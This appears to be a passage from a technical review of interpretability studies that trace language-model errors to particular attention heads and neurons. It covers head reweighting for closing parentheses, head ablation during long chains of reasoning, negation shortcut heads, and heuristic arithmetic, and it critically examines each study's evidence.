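In a related method, described in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned one multiplier per attention head and applied it before the head's output entered the residual stream, so later layers could respond to the change. With ten training examples, the method averaged 74.95% over six classification tasks and four models, compared with 71.22% for the best of three standard fine-tuning methods. The standard methods did better with about 300 or more examples.

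In Llama-3.2-1B, two heads received larger multipliers on all four tasks that the researchers examined in detail. Switching both heads off lowered average accuracy from 70.68% to 66.81%, but doubling their output raised it only to 71.67%. So a model may rely on a head even if few of its errors occur because that head is too weak.

Another head received a much larger multiplier only in the task of detecting phishing addresses. It attends to the word "Phishing" in the solved examples whether or not the new address is a phishing one. Strengthening it may therefore work partly by making the model more likely to give that answer.

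### How RASteer chooses and strengthens heads

Rai and colleagues' method, RASteer, learns no weights. It ranks the heads by how well they do on the training prompts and multiplies the outputs of the best ones by a common factor:

1. Count the sub-tasks on which each head ranks the right closing token first at least 70% of the time, and sort the heads by that count.
2. Sort heads with the same count by F1, averaged over the four sub-tasks. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.
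3. Take the top heads, up to 60, and multiply their outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0 before adding them to the residual stream.
4. Choose the factor for each model on prompts set aside for this purpose.

RASteer strengthens the same heads on every prompt and at every position, because code completion has to work without advance information about how many parentheses a line needs or where they go. This makes the test stricter, since a change that helps with four parentheses must not make the answers worse when the line needs one. It also changes the inputs to components in later layers, both at the last position and at earlier ones, so RASteer does more than increase the heads' direct contributions at the last position.

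The ranking is less selective than it sounds. A head that promotes all four closing tokens on every prompt would have an F1 of 67%. Ranking heads by the number of sub-tasks they do well on should put better heads above it, but each model has only one to seven heads that reach 70% on two or more sub-tasks. After those, the method moves on to heads that do well on a single sub-task, then to heads that do well on none.

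In GPT-2 Small, only 12 heads reach 70% on any sub-task. A top 60 covers 42% of the model's 144 heads, and at least 48 of the 60 don't reach 70% on any sub-task. By the paper's definition, nearly all of these heads implement faulty mechanisms. Results with five or ten heads are therefore much better evidence about reliable components than results with 60.

### Results on parentheses

RASteer greatly improved accuracy on the harder sub-tasks. Multiplying the outputs of five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and using ten heads raised its accuracy on four to about 100%. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Larger models generally needed fewer heads. Accuracy on one and two parentheses was already almost perfect and remained so.

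Ranking components by F1 worked best overall. Ranking by recall worked better than by precision, and Rai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on components that promote the right token along with competing tokens.

Strengthening neurons did little, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening 60 neurons had no effect on the three-parenthesis task. Rai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neuron can favour at most two of the four answers, or because neurons need other components to have an effect. But GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and about 307,000 neurons, so one neuron probably adds much less to the logits than one head. To show that neurons are less suitable for other reasons, an experiment would have to compare sets of heads and neurons that contribute similar amounts. The paper's main text describes strengthening heads and neurons together as comparable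 to strengthening heads alone, while its appendix describes it as better.

Rai and colleagues looked into why GPT-2 Small still failed on four parentheses. Only one of its heads reaches 70% on that sub-task, but the same is true of GPT-2 Medium, which RASteer repaired. GPT-2 Small's top 60 heads did not seem noisier either, since their F1 scores were distributed similarly to GPT-2 Medium's. The researchers attribute the failure to an unexplored factor. This is a problem for their account, because the measures they use to identify reliable heads do not predict which of these two models will improve.

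### Effects on programming and arithmetic

To find out whether the change damaged other abilities, Rai and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. They strengthened the 20 top heads from the parentheses ranking. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
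| CodeLlama-7b | 50 (30.48%) | 49 (29.87%) | −1 |
| Llama2-7b | 19 (11.58%) | 28 (17.07%) | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 17 (10.36%) | 18 (10.97%) | +1 |

For CodeLlama and Pythia, a change of one problem is too small to mean anything. Llama2's nine extra problems may be a real improvement, but twenty heads was the best of the settings tried for that model. The paper doesn't report whether the models had previously failed the newly solved problems because of parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points, or about two problems. The results support the more modest claim that strengthening a few heads leaves general programming ability roughly intact.

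The arithmetic experiment used prompts with two numbers between 0 and 500 and one operation. Because this task has no sub-tasks like those for parentheses, Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by recall alone and strengthened the top 30.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
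| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0.00% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

The paper's headline figure of about 20 points is Pythia's gain on multiplication. The median gain across the twelve results is 2.25 points. GPT-2 XL did not improve on three of the four operations, and Llama3-8b's gains were small except on multiplication.

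Llama3-8b gains 0.09 points on subtraction, which is less than one problem in the 350-problem test set the paper describes. All the percentages in the table would fit a set of 1,200 problems, in which case the gain is one problem.

Arithmetic is also a weaker test of the theory than parentheses. A head can have high recall and still promote wrong answers, so the top 30 heads need not be sound in the paper's sense. Where GPT-2 XL scores zero both before and after strengthening, it may have no reliable component to strengthen, which would fit the explanation that some errors come from a missing mechanism.

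### Choosing the heads from a circuit

Rai and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on activation patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt with an extra open parenthesis, then measured how far this moved the model's prediction away from the right token. The heads with the largest effects form a circuit, which can include heads that do intermediate work in the middle of the prompt. They then strengthened the circuit's heads in the same way as the heads RASteer selects.

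In models with more than a billion parameters, the circuit's heads worked about as well as RASteer's. In the smaller GPT-2 models, the circuit's heads did not help with four parentheses, and adding more of them sometimes lowered accuracy.

The comparison puts the circuit method at a disadvantage because patching requires prompts that the model gets right. None of the GPT-2 models gets any four-parenthesis prompt right, so their circuit rankings contain no information about that sub-task, whereas RASteer scores heads on it directly. Surprisingly, strengthening the heads that the circuit method picked in GPT-2 XL repaired the model's answers on four-parenthesis prompts, even though the ranking came only from prompts that needed one or two parentheses.

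The two methods often choose different heads. In CodeLlama, each method needs five heads to reach about 100% on four parentheses. Three heads appear in both sets, and strengthening only those three is enough. The shared heads are also enough in Llama2-7b. In Pythia, the two sets share only one head, and strengthening it alone does nothing. Strengthening the other four heads from either set works, so two sets with no heads in common can each repair the model.

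Rai and colleagues regard this as evidence that useful mechanisms are redundant. It also shows that a successful repair is weak evidence of where the fault was, since an experimenter who tried only one set would have credited its four heads. However, Pythia was already right on 83% of these prompts, so neither set had many errors to correct.

A final experiment shows that strengthening heads that matter to a task can also lower accuracy. Strengthening ten RASteer heads raises GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. When the researchers also strengthened five circuit heads that act earlier in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it fell almost to zero. These heads write to other positions, so they cannot add to the final logits directly. They lowered accuracy by changing what later components received, an effect that a sum of direct contributions does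 not include.

### Whether a successful repair confirms the diagnosis

The parentheses results show that the models had the information they needed. Multiplying a head's output by a fixed number adds no information about the prompt, yet the same heads and factor produce the right answer on all four sub-tasks. The model's activations must therefore already differ between a line that needs three parentheses and one that needs four. Like the accuracy of GPT-2 XL's head L30H16, this suggests that the model can distinguish the prompts, though perhaps only by their length.

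The repair is weaker evidence that faulty components had outweighed sound ones. If they had, the strengthened heads should favour the right token on the prompts that the model gets wrong. The paper's list of accurate heads suggests that they often do not. In Pythia, strengthening five heads is enough to repair the answers on four parentheses. The ranking rule puts the model's four heads that generalise to two sub-tasks among those five, but none of the four reaches 70% on four parentheses. Three do well on one and two parentheses, and the other does well on two and three. GPT-2 Medium has only one head that reaches 70% on four parentheses, so at least nine of its ten strengthened heads do not.

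Such heads could still help. A head might rank "))" first on these prompts but give "))))" a higher logit than ")))", which would be enough if the model's wrong answer was ")))". A head might also help through its effect on later layers. In either case, the repair involves more than giving extra weight to heads that were right.

Scaling might instead make the model favour longer closing tokens whatever the prompt. The results on one and two parentheses are evidence against a very large shift of this kind, which would make the model close those lines with too many parentheses. With enough heads, the larger models also get three parentheses right, so the shift cannot always favour "))))" either.

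But a moderate shift could fit all these results. In an invented example, "))))" is one logit behind ")))" when the line needs four parentheses and four logits behind when it needs three, so the model writes ")))" in both cases. Adding two logits to "))))" on every prompt puts it one ahead in the first case and leaves it two behind in the second, so both answers are now right. The same repair could work on any model in which "))))" trails by less when four parentheses are needed. The model's fault would be a fixed preference for short closings, perhaps from label-biased components, and strengthening heads would be just one of many ways to offset it.

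Researchers could easily test this by learning four constants, one for each closing token, and adding them to the model's logits on every prompt. If that also brought accuracy to 100%, the repair would not depend on any special quality of the chosen heads. Rai and colleagues report no such test, but Chang and colleagues' calibration is a control of this kind, and it accounted for most of the gain in three of their four models.

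They also report none with random heads, in the main text or the appendix. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen heads, or of the lowest-ranked ones, would show whether the ranking matters. The circuit comparison is a partial substitute. It shows that some sets of heads don't work in small models, but also that quite different sets work in larger ones. Keng and Sun's study illustrates why random controls are useful. When they removed the most accurate components, scores on choosing definitions fell much faster than when they removed random ones. On identifying jargon, both kinds of removal had about the same small effect, so the components' individual accuracy didn't indicate their importance on that task.

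Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful intervention can be misleading. They repeated an experiment that made Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of 16 heads. The original researchers had chosen these heads because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. This simple edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones.

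Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With optimised edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen 16, and both came close to fine-tuning all the layers' attention outputs. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective on their own. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

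This result does not fully carry over to RASteer, which can only amplify a head's existing output. Random heads might well do worse than chosen ones under that limit, as they did under Wang and Veitch's simple edit. But that difference would not prove that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads, since it vanished when Wang and Veitch used a better edit.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the more general point that changing a model's behaviour with an edit at one place doesn't show that the edit is necessary, that it is the best one available, or that edits work better where the evidence for localisation is stronger. Pythia's two separate repairs show that an edit can work without being necessary.

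Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well RASteer works. They describe their ranking and fixed multipliers as simple heuristics, and note that treating the logits as a sum may overlook components that suppress noise. Their account could be tested more directly on prompts that a model gets wrong. If their account is correct, the chosen heads' contributions should favour the right token over the model's answer even before strengthening, and the size of that advantage should predict how large a multiplier the repair needs.

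## Errors traced to a few attention heads: long reasoning and negation

If a model outputs a wrong token because some components outweigh the reliable ones, removing the opposing components should correct the error, just as strengthening the reliable ones can. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed single attention heads while models worked through long chains of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues (2026) switched off attention in the later layers while models completed negated sentences. In both studies, the models often then gave the right answer, and both teams concluded that the models already had a correct mechanism, which certain heads had overridden.

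### Where long chains of reasoning go wrong

Language models solve many problems more accurately when they write out the intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought. Their accuracy still drops when a problem needs many more steps than those in training, even if no single step is harder. Li and colleagues studied this drop on seven tasks of adjustable length, using four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B). For each task, they listed the possible kinds of error and classified each failure by the first mistake in the chain. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B and shows the kinds of error that each made up at least 30% of the total.

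| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy | Main kinds of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (parity) | Track a coin while 50 people flip it or leave it | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiplication | Multiply a three-digit by a six-digit number | 40.0% | Wrong digit, wrong shift | 96.3% |
| Last letters | Join the last letters of ten words | 2.0% | Wrong joining | 52.1% |
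| Folder log | Track folder depth over 30 operations | 53.0% | Wrong operation, wrong sum | 56.4% |
| Long sums | Add and subtract 50 numbers | 41.0% | Wrong operation | 76.3% |
| Counting | Total the fruit in 30 sentences | 52.0% | Wrong name | 96.2% |
| Homework times | Count which of 20 time spans include a given time | 1.5% | Wrong time, wrong judgement | 100% |

The most common mistakes are simple. Many occur because the model loses its place in a long input, and the calculation itself causes less trouble. In the coin task, the model writes one line per person, such as "Ethan flips the coin", and its usual mistake is to name someone out of turn. It makes far fewer errors in tracking whether the coin shows heads or tails. In multiplication, a typical mistake is to skip a digit of the second number.

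The kind of error also depends on the model. On the coin task, 72.4% of Llama-3-8B's errors come from copying the final state incorrectly into its conclusion.

Li and colleagues suggest that longer problems intensify a competition between heads, but a constant error rate per step could also explain their error counts. If Qwen2.5-7B had a 1.5% chance of a mistake at every step, it would solve about 86% of ten-step problems and 47% of fifty-step problems. Longer problems would then produce more of the mistakes that can happen at every step, but no more of those that can happen only once, such as misreading the coin's initial state. To show that competition intensifies, the researchers would need to measure the error rate per step, or the strength of the competing heads, at different problem lengths.

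### Heads that write the answer and heads that prepare it

A chain of reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens, but direct contributions describe only one prediction at a time. Because most coin-flip errors are wrong names, the researchers could concentrate on the token where the model picks a name. They compared ten cases in which Qwen2.5-7B picked the right name with ten in which it picked a wrong one.

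They first looked for answer-writing heads, which put information about the predicted token into the residual stream at the last position. For each head, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream just after the head's layer of attention, with and without the head's output. The head's score is the share of the predicted token's probability that disappears when its output is subtracted:

score = (p with the head − p without it) / p with the head.

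A few heads in layers 20 to 26 of 28 had scores of around 0.8. For randomly chosen tokens, the highest average score was about 0.06. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong predictions, so the model seems to use largely the same heads for both.

Two of these heads, L22H1 and L23H11, promoted both candidate names. On the prompts that the model got wrong, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.47 in the heads' direct contributions and the right name 4.33, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Rai and colleagues describe the same noisy promotion for parentheses.

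The amount of overlap depends on the measure. Without the division in the formula, the top heads lie almost entirely in the last two or three layers. Ranking heads by the logit they give the predicted token picks out mainly first-layer heads. Li and colleagues prefer their own score partly because it gives the most similar heads for right and wrong predictions, so the overlap is not fully independent evidence that both kinds of prediction share the same heads. The ranks of the two names in L22H1 and L23H11 are better evidence because they show directly that each head promotes both names.

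The researchers then looked for processing heads, which prepare the information that answer-writing heads use. A processing head can act anywhere in the text, so they set each head's output to zero at every position and measured how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. Ten heads in layers 0 and 3 were necessary for both right and wrong predictions. Removing any one of these "basic" heads reduced the probability of the original prediction almost to zero.

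The paper calls the other influential heads correct processing heads if they supported right predictions and erroneous processing heads if they supported wrong ones. The two groups had almost no heads in common, partly because the paper classes any head essential to both kinds of prediction as basic and excludes it from the comparison.

### Removing a single head

In the ten cases where the model predicted the wrong name, removing any one of four heads (L0H0, L0H1, L0H7 or L13H14) raised the right name's probability by about 0.6 on average. Because ten cases is a small sample, Li and colleagues repeated the test on new samples of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions from the coin and multiplication tasks. Removing one erroneous processing head again corrected many of the wrong predictions and left most of the right ones intact.

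The effect depends on which head is removed. The researchers removed each of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads in turn, and the ten whose removal raised the right name's probability most were exactly the ten they had identified as erroneous processing heads. Some agreement was to be expected, since any probability the wrong name loses must go to other tokens, but these need not include the right name. Removing a basic head, for example, lowers the probability of both names.

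Two further checks support the view that removing L0H7 releases a mechanism the model already has. After the removal, the answer-writing heads L22H1 and L23H11 gave the right name more support and the wrong name less. The researchers also repeated their search for correct processing heads on the corrected predictions, and 14 of the top 15 heads were the same as for predictions that had been right from the start. This overlap may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if the 15 include the ten basic heads, two thirds of the list would match under almost any mechanism.

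The size of the effect is difficult to reconcile with a close contest that one head happens to tip. Over 100 wrong names, the average entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions was 0.097. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With only two candidates, an entropy of 0.097 corresponds to about 98% for one and 2% for the other. To raise the right name from 2% to 62%, the gap between the two logits would have to change by about 4.4. The entropies vary from case to case, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the wrong name is usually much more probable and that removing one early head has a large effect later in the model.

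### Correcting errors while the model writes

Li and colleagues turned these findings into a method called test-time correction of reasoning, which removes heads only when the model seems uncertain. For each model they first collected 8 to 10 erroneous processing heads that together covered the main kinds of error on five of the tasks. The method then works as follows:

1. Calculate the entropy of each next-token prediction. If it is 0.3 or less, accept the prediction.
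2. If it is higher, pass the text so far to a separate small model, which ranks the candidate heads by how likely their removal is to correct the prediction.
3. Repeat the prediction three times, each time with one of the three top-ranked heads switched off.
4. Use the token that wins a majority vote.

The small model, called the head selector, is a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on errors from the same five tasks. For new errors from those tasks, it picked a head whose removal corrected the error 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the model being corrected, compared with 21% to 42% for a candidate picked at random. For errors from the two tasks left out of its training, it succeeded 36% to 82% of the time, compared with 19% to 32% for random choice. These figures exclude the few errors that no candidate head could correct.

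The researchers also tested an "oracle" version, which replaces the entropy rule with exact knowledge of where the model goes wrong. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks.

| Model | Unmodified | Test-time correction | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

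The paper's figure of 61.3% for the oracle version is slightly too high, since its seven scores average 60.9%. Ordinary test-time correction raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1%.

Much of the difference between the two versions probably comes from the entropy rule. On all seven tasks, the average entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's errors is below the 0.3 threshold. On coin flips it is 0.097, so at most about a third of the sampled errors can have exceeded the threshold. Consistent with this, test-time correction gained 12.1 points on coin flips, while the oracle version gained 32.9. Qwen3-8B's errors on the last-letters task had an average entropy of 0.000. The rule can rarely detect such confident errors, and accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 68.0%.

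A better detector might use the heads' outputs instead. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and reports that the outputs of some attention heads drift towards a shared region of their possible values in the incorrect ones. Closeness to that region distinguished correct from incorrect solutions well. This doesn't show that those heads cause the errors, because faulty input from earlier components could also make their outputs drift.

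The oracle results also need some caution. Marking a token as wrong already gives the model useful information, because it could then simply choose the next most likely token. Li and colleagues tested a baseline that excludes the model's original prediction and samples again. It raised accuracy slightly on coin flips but lowered it considerably on multiplication and the folder task. Excluding a token known to be wrong could hardly lower accuracy, so this test presumably used the entropy rule and often discarded right tokens. A fair baseline for the oracle version would exclude only tokens that the oracle had marked as wrong.

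The choice of head matters, since the trained selector beat a random choice among the candidates in both versions of the method. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to produce the right tokens at the same kinds of position, which raised its average accuracy to only 43.9%. They don't report results for a vote over three ordinary predictions with every head left on. Because the models generate text by sampling, some errors may be chance errors that a vote alone would correct.

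The method also transfers to other problems, with smaller gains. Without further training of the selector, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% on Big-GSM, a set of math word problems that need many steps. A simpler version switches off one fixed head per task whenever entropy rises above 0.4. On DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to check and revise its own reasoning, this version raised average accuracy over three tasks from 43.6% to 47.6% and shortened responses by 13.6%.

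In some cases, even knowing exactly where the errors were helped little or not at all. Llama-3-8B solved none of the six-digit multiplication problems, with or without the oracle. On the long sums, Phi-3-mini improved only from 1% to 4% with either version. Removing a head can reveal the right answer only if the rest of the model promotes it, and these models may have no reliable mechanism for solving these problems. Alternatively, the candidate list may lack the relevant heads, or the models may make too many errors on these problems to correct them all.

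### Models that react to "not" and still answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much shorter task. Their prompts come in pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has one right answer for the positive prompt ("frog") and one for the negative prompt ("dog"). The dataset has 648 pairs, made from 162 questions in four wordings. They tested six base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

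The model counts as correct if it gives the right answer a higher logit than the other answer in the pair, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 92% to 97% on the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% on the negative ones.

The low accuracy might mean that the models ignore "not". To test this, the researchers defined a second measure, sensitivity. A model is sensitive on a pair if changing the positive prompt into the negative one moves the logits in the right direction:

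logit("dog") − logit("frog") is larger on the negative prompt than on the positive one.

All six models were sensitive on more than 95% of the pairs, so they clearly react to the negation.

Sensitivity is a much easier test than accuracy. If "frog" led "dog" by six logits on the positive prompt and by one on the negative prompt, the model would pass the sensitivity test but still answer the negative prompt incorrectly. Even a shift of a tenth of a logit would be enough to pass. High sensitivity therefore shows that some part of the model responds to the negation, but not that this part would produce the right answer if nothing opposed it. The word "indeed" in the positive prompts may also increase sensitivity by strengthening "frog".

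The accuracy figures are also limited because a negative prompt usually has far more right answers than a positive one. Most animals are not amphibians, so a model might give "frog" a higher logit than "dog" and still write "cat", which is also right. To check whether their choice of words mattered, Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right answers and several wrong ones. Accuracy on the negative prompts was then 53% to 64%, a little higher but still far below accuracy on the positive ones. Averaging logits still doesn't show how often the model would write any right answer. Measuring that would require adding up the probabilities of the right answers.

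### Switching off the later attention layers

To find what favoured the wrong answer, Zhou and colleagues developed a gentler alternative to setting a head's output to zero. Attention heads that are not useful on a given input tend to put most of their weight on the first token, which is only a start marker. This is called an attention sink. The researchers imitated it by letting a head attend only to the first token and the current one. The head can still produce an output, but it cannot bring in information from elsewhere in the sentence.

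This keeps the model closer to its normal state. Without intervention, the last position of the prompts already gives those two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention, averaged over all heads and layers.

The researchers applied the restriction to every attention layer from a chosen layer to the end of the network, and tried each layer as the starting point. The table shows the best result for each model.

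| Model | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | Sensitivity | Negative prompts after ablation | Layers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 to 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 to 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 to 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 to 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 to 32 |
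| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 to 32 |

The gains range from 7.8 points for Qwen2.5 to 20.7 for Mistral. The researchers conclude that some attention heads in the later layers promote "frog" because of its association with "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contains "not". They call these shortcut attention heads.

The improvement is substantial, but most of the errors remain. The ablation removed between 18% and 38% of each model's errors, and accuracy afterwards was still only 64% to 69%. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as shortcuts in earlier layers or in feed-forward layers, or a negation mechanism too weak to produce the right answer even after the ablation. The figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

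Skipping the later layers altogether, by applying the logit lens partway through the network, helped less, with best accuracies between 54% and 62%. One likely reason is that the later feed-forward layers help turn the negation into a suitable answer, and they still run when only attention is restricted. The logit lens's poor fit to earlier layers may also explain some of the difference.

The ablation barely lowers accuracy on the positive prompts. By the layer where accuracy on negative prompts peaks, accuracy on positive ones has almost reached its normal value, and the remaining attention layers improve only the positive answers. A head that raises "frog" after "amphibian" helps when the sentence is positive and hurts when it is negative, even if it does exactly the same thing in both. The researchers tested only these pairs, so the ablation's effect on ordinary text, where late attention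 may matter more, is unknown.

A finer experiment on Llama-3.1-8B restricted attention in a small window of layers instead of ablating everything after a certain point. Accuracy on negative prompts fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and hardly changed when it was much later. The model therefore seems to handle negation in its middle layers, with the shortcut acting only a few layers later. The experiment still treats each layer's attention as a unit, so it can't identify the individual heads behind the shortcut.

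### When the shortcut arises and what it competes with

All six models were base models, so their bias towards the positive answer must come from pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. To see when the bias appears, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pre-training. Accuracy on negative prompts fell steeply early on, then rose and levelled off, while the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage.

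The early drop is good evidence of a systematic bias, because a model that was guessing would stay near 50%. The drop is consistent with the model first learning which words go together and only later learning to use "not" well enough to overcome some of those associations. But the curve measures the whole model's answers, and the researchers did not ablate attention in the early versions, so it does not establish that the shortcut heads formed at the same time as the drop.

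The mechanism that competes with the shortcut could work in two ways. The model might promote animals in general and then push down the amphibians, which the paper calls suppression. Or it might build a representation of "not an amphibian" as a concept of its own and promote words that fit it, which the paper calls construction. The researchers traced the process through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found signs of both:

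1. Attention in the early layers carries information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple linear classifier could tell from the activations there, almost without error, whether the phrase was negated.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries the combined meaning to the last position. When the researchers replaced these layers' attention outputs with those from the positive prompt, many right answers flipped to wrong ones.
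3. The logit lens shows what this attention promotes. For "not gas" it promotes "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it promotes "inland". At the same time it lowers some words related to the negated phrase, such as "Europeans" when the phrase is "Europe".
4. Later feed-forward layers in Llama turn the concept into specific answers. For things that are not gases at room temperature, one direction in layer 22 promotes "metal" and "silver".

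To measure how common this was, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check the ten most promoted tokens in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one token related to the negated concept for more than 80% of the prompts. For just over 30%, it found words related to the original phrase among the tokens that attention lowered most. They therefore regard construction as the main mechanism.

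The 80% figure comes from a lenient test, which requires only one related word among 90. Under the labelling instructions, even "Remaining" counts as a sign of "not biodegradable". A check with mismatched concepts would show how often the labelling model finds a related word by chance. The evidence for the last step is weaker. The researchers broke the feed-forward outputs into simpler directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each output from a small number of learned directions. They inspected about 50 directions for each of 20 prompts and could interpret only 13 directions, which came from eight of the prompts.

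The experiments that replace or restrict attention are stronger evidence for a correct mechanism than the sensitivity figures alone, because they change the model's answers. Together they show that the model needs middle-layer attention to answer negative prompts correctly.

### What a head does when its removal helps

The two studies use similar language but trace errors to very different numbers of heads. Li and colleagues correct many errors by removing one head for one prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues get their best result by restricting all attention in 16 of the 32 layers, which contain half of the model's 1,024 heads.

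The shortcut heads act late in the network, at the position where the model gives its answer. They carry information about "amphibian" to that position, which raises the score of "frog". By contrast, of the eight candidate erroneous processing heads in Qwen2.5-7B, five are in the first layer and the other three are in the next three layers.

A first-layer head such as L0H7 receives only the original token vectors and information about their positions, so it is hard to see how it could carry out faulty reasoning. It can't be where the model works out whose turn it is and gets it wrong, so it must supply some simpler information that later components use badly.

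Copying may cause these errors. Many transformers have heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. These heads rely on earlier ones that record which token came before which. Names repeat in the coin task. In the paper's ten-step example, Matthew appears three times, followed once by Daniel and twice by Ethan. A model that copied the name after Matthew could easily continue from the wrong place in the list, and longer lists would offer more wrong places. If a first-layer head supports this copying and is removed, the answer would then depend on a slower but more reliable way of keeping count. Li and colleagues also suspect that erroneous processing heads respond to local patterns such as repetition, but they don't test what the heads attend to. If copying is the cause, the wrong names should tend to be ones that follow the same person elsewhere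 in the list.

Removing these heads might also act as a general disturbance that dislodges an established wrong answer the heads didn't cause. Setting a first-layer head to zero at every position alters the input to all later layers across the whole text, and zero may be a value the head never normally produces. Most of the 784 heads don't have this effect when removed, so disturbing just any head isn't enough, but a few early heads could still be better places to disturb the model. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its output on a similar problem that the model solved, would be a more informative test.

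The candidate lists also differ between models. Phi-3-mini's nine candidates are spread from layer 1 to layer 21, with none in the first layer (layer 0). Whatever explains the first-layer heads in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore not apply to other models.

The study's own lists provide the strongest evidence against calling these heads faulty. Two of Qwen2.5-7B's eight candidates, L0H3 and L3H11, are also among the ten basic heads in the coin task, where removing either one destroys both right and wrong predictions. Yet the researchers removed L3H11 to correct wrong digits in multiplication, so a head that is indispensable in one task can cause errors in some cases of another. Test-time correction therefore can't remove such heads permanently and needs a selector that processes the text before switching any of them off.

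*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports the same dependence on the test in a much smaller model. Removing a few heads, including L5H11, made GPT-2 much less sensitive to negation on the study's main sentences but had the opposite effect on a separate dataset, xNot360. L5H11 therefore looks like part of the correct mechanism if only the main sentences are tested, and like a shortcut head if only xNot360 is.

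## Arithmetic errors as gaps in a collection of heuristics

The repairs for parentheses, long reasoning and negation gave more influence to something the model already did correctly. In arithmetic, there may be no such mechanism to strengthen. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models add and subtract using thousands of neurons that each apply a partial rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", rather than a general procedure. The model gets a problem right when enough of these rules point to the correct number. It can therefore make an error without any faulty component, because the rules that apply to a problem may be too few or too weak to single out the right answer.

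### From a subtraction to a few thousand neurons

The study covers four models, but its main results come from Llama-3-8B. The prompts are problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Llama-3-8B has a single token for every number up to 999, so it gives the whole answer in one prediction. It gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions.

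To find the circuit, the researchers applied activation patching to one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time, on problems that the model solves. They replaced the component's output with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =".

Few attention heads mattered. L16H21 copies the first number to the last position, L15H13 copies the second number, and L2H2 copies the operation. The feed-forward layers from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer at the last position. A linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream only at about layer 16 and later.

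The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the output of every component outside it with that component's average over many problems. They scored the result by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component averaged and 1 is the full model's score. The circuit scored 0.96, so it gives the right answer a high logit but doesn't necessarily rank it first. On problems the model solves, a score below 1 means that another token has a higher logit than the right answer, and two neighbouring numbers can have almost the same logit.

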